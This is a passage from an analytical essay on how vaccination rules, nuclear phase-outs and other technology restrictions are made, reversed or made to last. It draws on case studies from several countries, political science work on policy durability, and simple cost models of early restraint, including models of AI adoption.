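Measles can spread after small drops in vaccination coverage. In a population with no immunity, one patient infects about 12 to 18 others. Stopping the spread therefore requires more than 92 to 94 per cent of people to be immune (1 − 1/R, where R is the number one patient infects). Two doses of vaccine protect about 97 per cent of people, so coverage has to be about 95 to 97 per cent. Among American children starting kindergarten, coverage fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–26. Unvaccinated families also tend to live near each other. One outbreak that began in April 2026, mostly within a single close-knit community, has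 reached 24 states.

Leicester's approach to smallpox would do much less against measles. Smallpox usually made people too ill to go out before they could infect many others. People with measles are contagious for four days before the rash appears, and the virus can linger in a room for two hours after they leave.

The measles epidemic began in Texas in early 2025 with two imported cases, according to CIDRAP's *US 'highly likely' to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026). That was months before Kennedy replaced the panel, so the timing does not support blaming his changes for the epidemic. Kindergarten coverage had been falling for years, and the federal government never stopped recommending the measles vaccine. Canada lost its elimination status in 2025, and Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia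 lost theirs on the same day as the United States. Federal policy may have made outbreaks harder to stop by discouraging parents from vaccinating their children, but no study has yet measured that effect. Most children whose parents might have been influenced by the 2025 and 2026 changes have not started school.

### Evidence about safety and evidence about trust

A fall in coverage is evidence that people have lost trust in a vaccine, but not that the vaccine is dangerous. RotaShield and the British MMR brands caused the harm that investigators suspected. The old whooping cough vaccine caused fevers but probably not brain damage, and the HPV vaccine did not cause the symptoms that Japanese newspapers attributed to it. Coverage collapsed for the two vaccines that researchers largely cleared, while parents reacted calmly to the confirmed problems.

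One explanation is that officials found the confirmed harms themselves and acted before campaigners did. Luck may also have helped. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* attributes doctors' continued trust in vaccine safety measures after the RotaShield withdrawal to the absence of deaths from the vaccine. RotaShield was also new, and few parents had strong views about it, so it would be risky to conclude that fast withdrawals always build trust.

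Past failures also affect how people respond to later reassurances. Japan has the lowest vaccine confidence in the world, according to *A Review of Parental Vaccine Hesitancy for Human Papillomavirus in Japan*, mainly because people worry about safety and effectiveness. Its government lost a major lawsuit over vaccine injuries in 1992, just before it stopped using MMR, and Parliament ended compulsory vaccination in 1994. Officials who had been through that had strong reasons to suspend the HPV recommendation quickly and few to restore it. Newspapers would blame them if a girl fell ill after they restored it, but nobody would connect a cancer decades later with a vaccination letter they had not sent.

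### The case against compulsion

Opponents of the Victorian vaccination acts argued that the state may punish people for harming others, but may not force a medical procedure on a healthy child to guard against a harm that might never happen. This civil-liberty objection applies even if vaccines are safe. Compulsion also requires more certainty than advice does, because people can decline bad advice. The smallpox vaccine did sometimes transmit other diseases, and a child hurt by compulsory vaccination has been harmed by the state. Britain had no compensation scheme for such injuries until 1979, when it began paying £10,000 to people with severe damage.

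Defenders of compulsory vaccination reply that refusing a vaccine also affects other people. Babies usually can't have the measles vaccine until they are about a year old, and some cancer patients can't have it at all, so both depend on the people around them being vaccinated. In 1905 the US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, upholding a $5 fine for a man who had refused smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. The court also said that such rules must be reasonable, and suggested that the state could not vaccinate someone whose health made the vaccine dangerous.

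Whether compulsion is necessary depends on the disease and the country. After California stopped accepting personal and religious objections in 2016, the share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8 to 95.6 per cent in a year. Sweden has no mandate and has long kept measles coverage at about 95 per cent or more. A government that can reach that level by persuasion has little reason to fine people. If persuasion isn't enough, the government should at least require some effort to get an exemption, as England did until 1907.

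The argument from liberty supports a conscience clause much better than it supports suspending a recommendation or withdrawing a product. The 1898 act let objectors refuse vaccination without stopping anyone else from getting it. Japanese parents already had the right to refuse the HPV vaccine in 2013, so the suspension gave them no new freedom and took away advice that turned out to be correct.

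## How restrictions come undone

The wording of a rule is a poor guide to how long it will last. In 1898, Parliament passed a conscience clause that let parents in England refuse smallpox vaccination. It was meant as a five-year experiment, but parents could still refuse half a century later, when compulsory vaccination ended. Belgium's nuclear phase-out law of 2003 had no expiry date, but parliament repealed it after 22 years. It helps more to know who gains from the rule, how many bodies can block its repeal, what the substitutes cost, and whether anyone could still bring the technology back.

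### Why some reforms survive

Political scientists call the effect of a policy on later politics "policy feedback". Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy gives some people money, rights or a market, and they then vote, lobby and invest to keep it. Feedback can also weaken a policy. In *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued that opposition builds when a policy imposes unexpected losses or when a more attractive alternative appears.

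Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Each was meant to benefit the general public, and well-organised groups stood to lose from it. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. But the groups that had lobbied for the old breaks stayed intact, and later Congresses gave them new ones and raised rates again. The 1978 deregulation of airlines survived. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines no longer had a regulator to ask for protection. They also spent heavily on new route networks that only made sense in an open market.

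Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts if it breaks up the coalition that supported the old policy and leads companies to invest in the new one. He studied only a handful of cases, all American, so his book is better evidence of how reforms survive than of how often they do.

His account fits the European cases well. The EU's labelling rules for genetically modified food created a market for certified GM-free products, and the farmers and food companies that supply it now defend the old rules against the gene-editing law. By contrast, Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out law left reactor owners with working plants and trained staff, and they had good reason to wait for a friendlier government, which they got in 2009.

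Rules are also harder to repeal when more bodies have to agree, as George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002). This explains why so few GM crops are grown in Europe, where a minority of governments can hold up an approval. But a demanding repeal process doesn't protect a rule that people widely ignore. The United States wrote its ban on alcohol into the Constitution in 1919, so repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The country still repealed the ban in 1933, when bootlegging was widespread and governments needed the tax revenue.

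New evidence has done less to end restrictions than one might hope. Kenya kept its ban on GM imports for nine years after a journal retracted the study behind it. The recent return to nuclear power owes little to new findings about reactor safety, which hardly changed between 2021 and 2025. But natural gas, the main substitute, became much more expensive. In August 2022, after Russia had cut its deliveries, gas in Europe briefly cost more than ten times its usual price.

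### Belgium: a repeal that came too late for five reactors

Belgium's 2003 law required all seven of the country's reactors to close and banned new ones. Parliament amended the law twice to give some of the oldest reactors ten more years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government began negotiating with Engie, the French company that owns the plants, to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out and the construction ban by a large majority, according to *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), an article from the nuclear industry's World Nuclear News.

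Three reactors had already closed by then, and two more closed later in 2025, after the law requiring their closure had been repealed. Running a reactor past its planned closing date requires preparation. For Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Engie had to submit safety studies and an upgrade plan, then take each reactor offline for about three months of work. The process took more than three years from the start of negotiations, and nobody had begun it in time for the two reactors that closed later in 2025.

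Engie's interests had also changed. As part of the deal on Doel 4 and Tihange 3, it agreed to pay the Belgian state €15 billion to take over the company's nuclear waste liabilities, and it was planning a future without Belgian reactors. A repeal allows a company to generate nuclear power but doesn't give it a reason to. This is the kind of policy feedback Patashnik describes, except that here the law changed the interests of the industry it was meant to close.

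The government therefore wants to buy the business. Talks began in April 2026 and cover all seven reactors, their staff and dismantling costs. The two sides have moved the target date for agreeing the main terms from 1 October to 4 November and then to 12 December, and they still disagree about the price. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover in case the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The government has also halted dismantling, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Belgiens riskante Wende in der Atompolitik*. Critics warn about safety and a possible bill in the billions.

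Belgium has repealed the law and extended two reactors to 2035. There are still only plans for the takeover, extending those two by another ten years, restarting any closed reactor and building new ones.

### Taiwan: a phase-out that outlived its law

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, and soon wrote that deadline into the Electricity Act. Voters repealed the deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but the government kept the policy. Two months later the economics minister ruled out any licence extensions or reactor restarts, citing strong public objection. The remaining reactors closed as their 40-year licences ran out, the last of them at Maanshan in May 2025.

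Opponents of the phase-out tried again that August with a referendum on restarting Maanshan. About 74 per cent of valid votes were in favour, but turnout was below 30 per cent, so the measure fell short of the required support from a quarter of all eligible voters. The opposition-controlled legislature then changed the law to allow referendums to be held alongside elections. The next nuclear referendum was held with local elections on 28 November 2026, and turnout was 62.79 per cent, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026).

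This time the question was whether to use nuclear power to revitalise the economy and abolish the nuclear-free policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives preliminary results of 4,557,768 votes against and 7,434,677 in favour, well above the 5,000,959 required. The 62 per cent share in favour was lower than in the referendum that failed. A change in voting procedure therefore did more to defeat the policy than any shift in opinion visible in these results.

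The vote gives the government a mandate to change course, but it doesn't authorise a restart or repeal the laws that still name a nuclear-free Taiwan as a goal. Wu (2026) reports in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* that the cabinet says it will respect the result but insists on assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and "social consensus". A government that wanted to delay could use the last two conditions alone to do so for years. Taiwan's government ignored the 2018 vote in much the same way, although President Lai Ching-te is more open to nuclear power than his predecessor.

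Taiwan Power Company, the state utility, applied in March 2026 to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant, which could be running again in about two years. A political scientist Wu interviewed saw almost no discussion of the question during the campaign and thought the opposition had used it to turn out its own voters. Support won this way may fade after an accident abroad or a dispute over where to bury the waste.

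### Spain: one extension and many promises

Spain agreed in 2019 to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035. The timetable came from a deal between the owners and the state's nuclear waste company, so a government doesn't need to repeal a statute to change it.

Pedro Sánchez's left-wing government made the first change itself in August 2026, when it let the two reactors at Almaraz run until June 2030, up to two years and eight months longer than planned. The ministry said wars in the Middle East and Ukraine risked causing price spikes, and insisted that the final closing date of 2035 still stood (World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026)). The extension is the only part of Spain's shift on nuclear power that any government has decided.

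The rest depends on the general election of 29 November 2026. The conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox together won 184 seats in the provisional count, eight more than they need for a majority, according to ECOticias' *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026). Both want to scrap the timetable. The PP has promised to process extensions for all five plants within its first hundred days, subject to approval by the nuclear regulator.

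Heatmap's *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) stresses that energy did not decide the election. But Spain could carry out its promises more easily than Belgium or Taiwan, because all seven of its reactors are still running and supply about a fifth of its electricity. According to the same article, a clean-energy lobbyist said in 2024 that Spain was following Germany's example. Spain did copy the timetable, but its government changed before the first scheduled closure.

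### Switzerland and Italy: permission to build

Switzerland is arguing about reactors that nobody has yet designed, while Belgium, Taiwan and Spain are arguing about existing ones. In 2017, Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned permits for new nuclear plants but let existing ones run for as long as they are safe. In 2025, the government proposed lifting the ban. The debate was still open in June 2026, when the Swiss public broadcaster SRF compared several countries' nuclear policies in *Atomkraft?*. Even if parliament lifts the ban, opponents can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. A company would then still have to find a site and funding.

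Italy's exit from nuclear power shows how long an exit can last once the plants have closed. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, large majorities voted to repeal three laws that supported nuclear power. None of the three questions was about closing existing reactors, but governments treated the result as an instruction to close them, and by 1990 Italy had none. From 2008, Silvio Berlusconi's government planned to build new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected that plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster.

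Giorgia Meloni's government is trying again to revive nuclear power in Italy. A bill her cabinet approved in 2025 would let ministers write the rules for a new generation of reactors. Italy still has some nuclear experience. The Italian power company Enel controls Endesa, which owns 36 per cent of Spain's Almaraz nuclear plant, and Italian engineers have continued to work on reactors abroad. But no Italian regulator has licensed a new power reactor for decades, and the bill does not order any to be built.

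### A law can be repealed, a dismantled reactor cannot

Germany's parliament banned new commercial reactors by ordinary statute and could lift the ban the same way. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the nuclear phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, helped write the first phase-out law. In March, the far-right Alternative for Germany proposed restarting nuclear power, according to *另類選擇黨欲重啟核電* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

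The greater obstacle is physical. After a reactor closes for good, engineers remove the fuel and flush the cooling circuit with chemicals to strip out radioactive deposits. They cut up the steam generators, the parts inside the reactor and finally the reactor vessel. Staff retire or move to other jobs, and suppliers stop making parts. Until the cutting begins, the owner can reverse the decision. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and American regulators cleared it to return to operation in 2025. A $1.5 billion federal loan helped finance the restart. Once the main components are gone, the owner would in effect have to build a new plant.

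Electricity prices that easily justify keeping a reactor open may be much too low to justify replacing it. A 1,400-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 11 million megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour sells for €30 more than it costs to generate, the reactor earns about €330 million a year. Ignoring interest, a €1 billion refurbishment would pay for itself in about three years. A new reactor costing €13 billion, roughly what the French utility EDF says it spent on Flamanville 3 before financing costs, would take nearly forty years.

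Supporters of a German restart point to the six reactors that closed between 2021 and 2023, where there has been less time for dismantling. They may be right that some could still be restarted with funding, but the owners have shown no interest, and the cost rises as dismantling continues. Belgium's government saw the same problem and stopped the dismantling before it had agreed to buy the plants. Japan had less of this problem because its moratorium left most reactors intact while regulators checked them.

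Dismantling the reactors makes Germany's nuclear exit very hard to reverse, whether or not the decision was sound. If the critics are right about the deaths from coal, the exit was a mistake that would now be expensive to correct.

### Do gradual decisions last longer?

A slow phase-out might last better than an abrupt one because it gives people time to prepare. Sweden's phase-out of nuclear power is the longest test of this idea. In March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Swedes voted on three proposals, all of which would eventually have ended nuclear power. The two that allowed more time won 58 per cent of the vote between them, and the third, which would have closed every reactor within ten years, won 39 per cent. Parliament then set 2010 as the final date.

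Sweden had six reactors in operation when it voted in 1980. The winning proposals let utilities finish another six, and by the mid-1980s all twelve were running and produced close to half of the country's electricity. Sweden therefore quickly became more dependent on nuclear power during the first years of the phase-out. Politicians who promised in 1980 to close reactors by 2010 gained votes immediately, while the cost of closing them would fall on their successors.

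Later Swedish politicians put off the nuclear phase-out, which was due by 2010. After Chernobyl, parliament decided that two reactors would close in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that plan in 1991. A new agreement in 1997 abandoned the 2010 deadline, and the state paid to close the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Sweden has since removed the limit on the number of reactors and offered subsidies for building them.

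Owners closed four other reactors between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as the phase-out did, because cheap electricity and a tax on nuclear capacity made them unprofitable. The phase-out did more lasting damage to skills. From 1987 to 2006, Swedish law prohibited even preparing designs and cost estimates for new reactors, a rule critics called the "thought ban".

The other gradual plans also did badly. Germany loosened its 2002 law after eight years, Belgium repealed its own after 22, and Spain's timetable is unlikely to last ten years. The faster exits have a better record. Italy's has lasted since 1990, and Germany completed its 2011 phase-out less than four months after the legal deadline. But Japan has partly reversed its halt, the most abrupt of all, because the reactors were still there to restart.

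These seven decisions are too few to establish a rule, and all of them concern nuclear power. They also aren't independent, since the war in Ukraine affected most of the countries at once. Outside nuclear power, slow restrictions have lasted well. Europe's asbestos bans took decades and its phase-out of incandescent bulbs took three years, and nobody is seriously trying to reverse either. In both cases manufacturers had switched to something else by the final deadline, so almost nobody stood to gain from going back. Sweden's timetable, by contrast, allowed thirty years but gave utilities no reason to replace the reactors.

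The pace of a restriction therefore seems to matter less than what people do in the meantime. A slow phase-out lasts if companies and customers use the time to change over. Otherwise, opponents have several elections in which to overturn it before it takes effect.

### How durable each reversal has been

In the table below, "high" means that the change has outlasted several governments or would be hard to undo. "Medium" means that it has held only in part or for a limited time. "Low" means that a government or court has undone it or is likely to.

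| Decision | Durability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's refusal to protect textile workers, 1809–1814 | High | Most workers had no vote, and investment in machines kept growing |
| EU halt on GM approvals, 1999 | Medium | It ended after five years, once governments had the rules they wanted |
| EU barriers to planting GM crops | High | A minority of governments can block approvals, and shoppers see little benefit |
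| Full GM rules for gene-edited plants, EU, 2018 | Low | A new law exempts many of these plants from 2028, unless a court overturns it |
| German phase-out, 2002 | Low | Owners kept working reactors and waited for a friendlier government |
| German phase-out, 2011 | High | Owners are dismantling the reactors |
| Japanese reactor halt, 2011 | Medium | Fifteen reactors have restarted, but 21 will never return |
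| Italian exit, 1987 | High | No reactors remained, and voters rejected new ones in 2011 |
| Swedish phase-out, 1980 | Low | Dependence on reactors grew while politicians put off closing them |
| Belgian phase-out, 2003 | Low | Gas became expensive, though five of seven reactors still closed |
| Taiwanese phase-out, 2016 | Medium | Every reactor closed, but voters have rejected the policy and one plant may return |
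| Spanish closure timetable, 2019 | Low | All seven reactors still run, and the likely next government opposes closure |
| Swiss ban on new reactors, 2017 | Medium | The government wants to lift it, but voters may have the final say |
| British and EU asbestos bans, 1999 | High | Industry had already changed to other materials |
| US asbestos ban, 1989 | Low | A court struck down most of it within about two years |
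| US asbestos ban, 2024 | Medium | Legal challenges have failed so far, but the last users have until 2037 |
| English vaccination exemption, 1898 | High | It ended most conflict with parents, and smallpox deaths stayed low |
| Japanese limits on whooping cough vaccination, 1975 | Low | Children died, and a vaccine with fewer side effects arrived in 1981 |
| Japanese suspension of HPV advice, 2013 | Medium | Officials risked blame for restoring the advice and waited almost nine years |
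| RotaShield withdrawal, 1999 | High | Safer vaccines replaced it |
| Cuts to the US childhood vaccine schedule, January 2026 | Low | A judge blocked them after ten weeks, though the president has tried again |

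## How timing affects the quality of a rule

A rule can last for decades and still be bad. Its quality depends partly on when a government writes it. A government has little evidence to go on if it acts early, but if it waits, it has to undo years of investment. Governments often wait until an accident or scandal forces a decision, and then they have public support but little time to think.

### Collingridge's dilemma

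The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, companies have built factories and customers have changed their habits, so control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

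Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem, so he advised governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure. Nuclear power has all of them. A vaccination programme has fewer, which is one reason American officials could suspend the RotaShield vaccine so quickly. Collingridge also wanted the people a technology affects to take part in decisions, but never explained how to identify them or give them influence.

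The dilemma is real, but it doesn't apply in every case. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed forty years of experience and found that rich countries had controlled many risks well. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Officials didn't need to understand a new engine to know what its exhaust would do. They did cut car emissions, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the roads. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were harder to calculate, but a few competent organisations ran the systems and almost everyone accepted the need for strict safety.

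Control was slower when the type of harm was newly discovered, when the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when one name covered many different things, as "artificial intelligence" does. Parson thinks a newly discovered type of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. Asbestos fits this view poorly, since Britain took decades to ban it after inspectors had shown that the dust scarred lungs. Parson also concedes that adding controls later works only if the damage is reversible.

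### Why policy moves in jumps

Collingridge's dilemma explains why control is difficult, but not why a government may do nothing for twenty years and then act within weeks. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so they leave most of them to small groups of officials, companies and experts. These groups change policy slowly, and a favourable public image protects them. If that image worsens, opponents take the issue to courts, other committees or state governments. Each success attracts more attention, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

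American nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases of abrupt policy change. Press coverage turned hostile and critics gained a hearing in more institutions well before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities had placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978. *The Politics of Attention* (2005) found a similar pattern in federal budgets, where most yearly changes were tiny and a few were enormous. This pattern describes past policy well, but it can't predict when the next large change will come.

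John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains sudden policy changes. Problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately, but occasionally they come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. People who have promoted a proposal for years can then present it as the answer to a current problem. Britain's response to the 1982 asbestos documentary fits this account, because ministers already had an inquiry's recommendations.

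Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters changed policy most when an organised group was ready to use them. American earthquake scientists and engineers had formed such a group, but hurricanes had no comparable lobby even though they struck more often. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, but gave shipowners until 2015 to finish replacing single-hulled tankers. So a sudden decision can take effect gradually, and its quality depends heavily on work done before the disaster.

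### When early restraint pays

A simple example shows what a government gains and risks by acting early. The government can restrain a new technology for one period, after which everyone learns whether it is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws the technology. The numbers are invented and could stand for billions of euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the technology proves harmful | 0.1 |
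| c | Benefit lost through early restraint | 4 |
| d | First-period damage that restraint avoids | 20 |
| K | Cost of withdrawing the technology if nobody restrained it | 60 |
| k | Cost of withdrawing it after restraint | 10 |

Without restraint, a harmful technology costs d + K = 80, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 80 = 8. With restraint, society loses 4 whatever happens and pays another 10 if the technology is harmful, for an expected cost of 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5. In general, restraint pays when

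p(K − k + d) > c.

Here the left side is 0.1 × 70 = 7 and the right side is 4, so restraint is worthwhile even though the technology is probably safe. It would be worthwhile at any chance of harm above about 6 per cent. Most of the gain comes from withdrawal being less disruptive, because fewer people have come to depend on the technology.

But governments don't always lift a restriction when the evidence clears a technology, as Kenya's long ban on GM imports showed. Let q be the chance that restraint outlives a finding of safety, and L the loss if it does. The technology is safe with probability 1 − p, so restraint now pays only when

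p(K − k + d) > c + (1 − p)qL.

With q = 0.2 and L = 30, the right side is 4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 30 = 9.4, which is more than 7, so the same restraint is no longer worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if q were below about 11 per cent or the chance of harm were above about 13 per cent. The case for acting early therefore depends both on how dangerous the technology is and on whether the government can end the restraint.

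The example also assumes that a government always withdraws a harmful technology. If withdrawal would cause a loss of 60 and continued use a further loss of only 40, the government may leave the technology in use. Early restraint then saves 30 in the second period instead of 50, and the left side falls from 7 to 5. Restraint is still slightly better if the government can lift it reliably.

### Waiting to learn and learning by use

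The economists Arrow and Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. People can still develop a wilderness they have preserved, but they can't restore one they have developed. Preservation therefore has an extra value whenever people expect to learn more, even if they don't mind taking risks, and an efficient policy generally restricts development somewhat. The same reasoning applies to restrictions, because a ban that nobody can lift also removes a future choice. This is why q and L belong in the calculation.

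*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extended the idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with AI in mind. In their model, the technology may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't go back to the old methods. Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely. The best policy in the model is to let industries with the least potential for harm adopt the technology first, and let the others follow as confidence grows.

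In their numerical example, the chance that the technology will cause a disaster starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. By their formula, twenty uneventful years reduce the chance to about 8 per cent, and forty years to about 3 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because damage in the model grows with capability, and because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

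Those figures are illustrative and shouldn't be used to set a timetable. They depend on the assumption that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times what an industry produces with the technology. Where the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement should speed up adoption. The figures also depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

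In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) reversed that last assumption, so that people discover harm only by using the technology. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. If they ignored what they could learn, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. But full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. If they can then stop, full use in that period is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39 per cent. If they can't stop, full use from the start is best only below about 15 per cent.

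Learning about a hazard through use works when the harm appears quickly, somebody is looking for it, and people can stop. The trials of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, were too small to reveal its rare side effect, so doctors discovered it only once the vaccine was in wide use, but they could then stop at once. Asbestos use rose for forty years, yet in that time people learned little from it about the cancers it would later cause.

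*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much of the harm it ignores. A company that learns something worrying can always go slower than the cap.

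The proof is less reassuring about politics because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator who always acts in the public interest and adjusts the cap as soon as the evidence changes. This is equivalent to setting q to zero in the example above.

### Are laws made in a crisis worse?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislators make serious mistakes when they act during a crisis and then can't easily correct them. Her evidence comes from American financial regulation. Romano explains in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that voters and newspapers demand action before anyone understands what went wrong. Congress then adopts proposals written for other problems, and the resulting laws stay in place because repealing them takes many steps. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this pattern an "Iron Law".

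The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees and restricted the other services auditors could sell, although research gave little reason to think these measures would prevent bad audits. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one of the act's costliest requirements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, ran to 848 pages and required agencies to write 400 rules. The agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. The act did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that Romano places at the centre of the crisis.

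In a later presentation, Romano (2024) reported that financial crises and financial laws tend to occur together, and that laws passed after crises have a significantly different regulatory impact from others. This is good evidence that crises produce regulation, but it doesn't show that the regulation is worse. Her comparison with international banking rules also weakens the case against haste. Central bankers negotiated the Basel II rules from 1998 to 2004, with technical expertise and little press attention. Romano thinks the Basel rules made the 2008 crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to hold the same mortgage-related assets. If she is right, expertise and time didn't prevent a serious mistake in Basel II.

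John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replies that without crises there would be hardly any reform to criticise. Investors are numerous and scattered, while financial firms are few, rich and organised, so the firms usually get their way. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), a crisis interrupts their dominance by giving politicians a reason to organise everyone else. If Congress legislated in calmer times, it might pass the law the industry wanted.

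Coffee also expects reforms to weaken once the public loses interest. Coffee (2018) observed that American financial rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, only two years after Dodd-Frank. The act's stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a severe downturn, may have been its most useful provision, and Congress relaxed them in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the looser rules, collapsed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve named the weaker standards as one of the causes.

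Bad crisis laws can last, as Romano fears, and good ones can be lost, as Coffee fears, depending on whom the law hurts. Organised companies can gradually weaken a rule that hurts them, as American banks did, but a rule may survive for years if the people it hurts are scattered or don't know what they have lost. Coffee's account fits the case of the British asbestos documentary, and Romano's fits Germany's hasty phase-out law of 2011, for which taxpayers later had to pay compensation. Neither has shown how crisis laws compare on average with the laws, or the inaction, there would have been instead.

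### Expiry dates

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. She suggests five or six years for financial laws, by which time people should understand both the crisis and the effects of the response. Under the procedure explained in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Congress would include criteria for judging the law in its text, and independent experts would apply them when it expired. Romano would also let regulators grant exemptions and run small experiments, so that the experts had something to compare.

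The evidence for sunset clauses is limited but fairly encouraging. In the late 1970s, 35 American states adopted laws that required periodic reviews of their agencies. Romano cites studies that found the reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others, though many states later decided that the reviews took too much time and money. Most of this evidence is qualitative, and reviewing a licensing board is much easier than reviewing the rules for a whole industry.

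Coffee objects that financial firms would capture the review. They would only have to block renewal, which is easier than passing a repeal. A safety rule can also lapse when almost nobody wants it to. An American programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against theft and attack expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick vote, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Other temporary laws last for decades. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, and then made many of its powers permanent.

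With the earlier example's rough numbers, if an expiry date halves q from 0.2 to 0.1, the right side falls from 9.4 to 6.7 and restraint is again the better choice, by 0.3. But the rule might also expire before anyone discovers that the technology is harmful, which would raise the cost of withdrawal from 10 back to 60. A 6 per cent chance of this would cancel the whole gain, since 0.1 × 0.06 × 50 = 0.3. An expiry date therefore suits a restriction that rests on weak evidence and does little harm if it lapses. For hazards that people can't undo, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force is safer.

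### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has such a review. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but use continued elsewhere and in other products. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments had already been discussing controls for several years, so they had proposals ready when public attention rose. They signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

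The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. Industrial countries agreed to freeze CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Manufacturers could start with the easiest replacements while they developed others. The gradual schedule kept early costs low in case the warnings proved exaggerated, and gave companies reason to expect the market for substitutes to grow.

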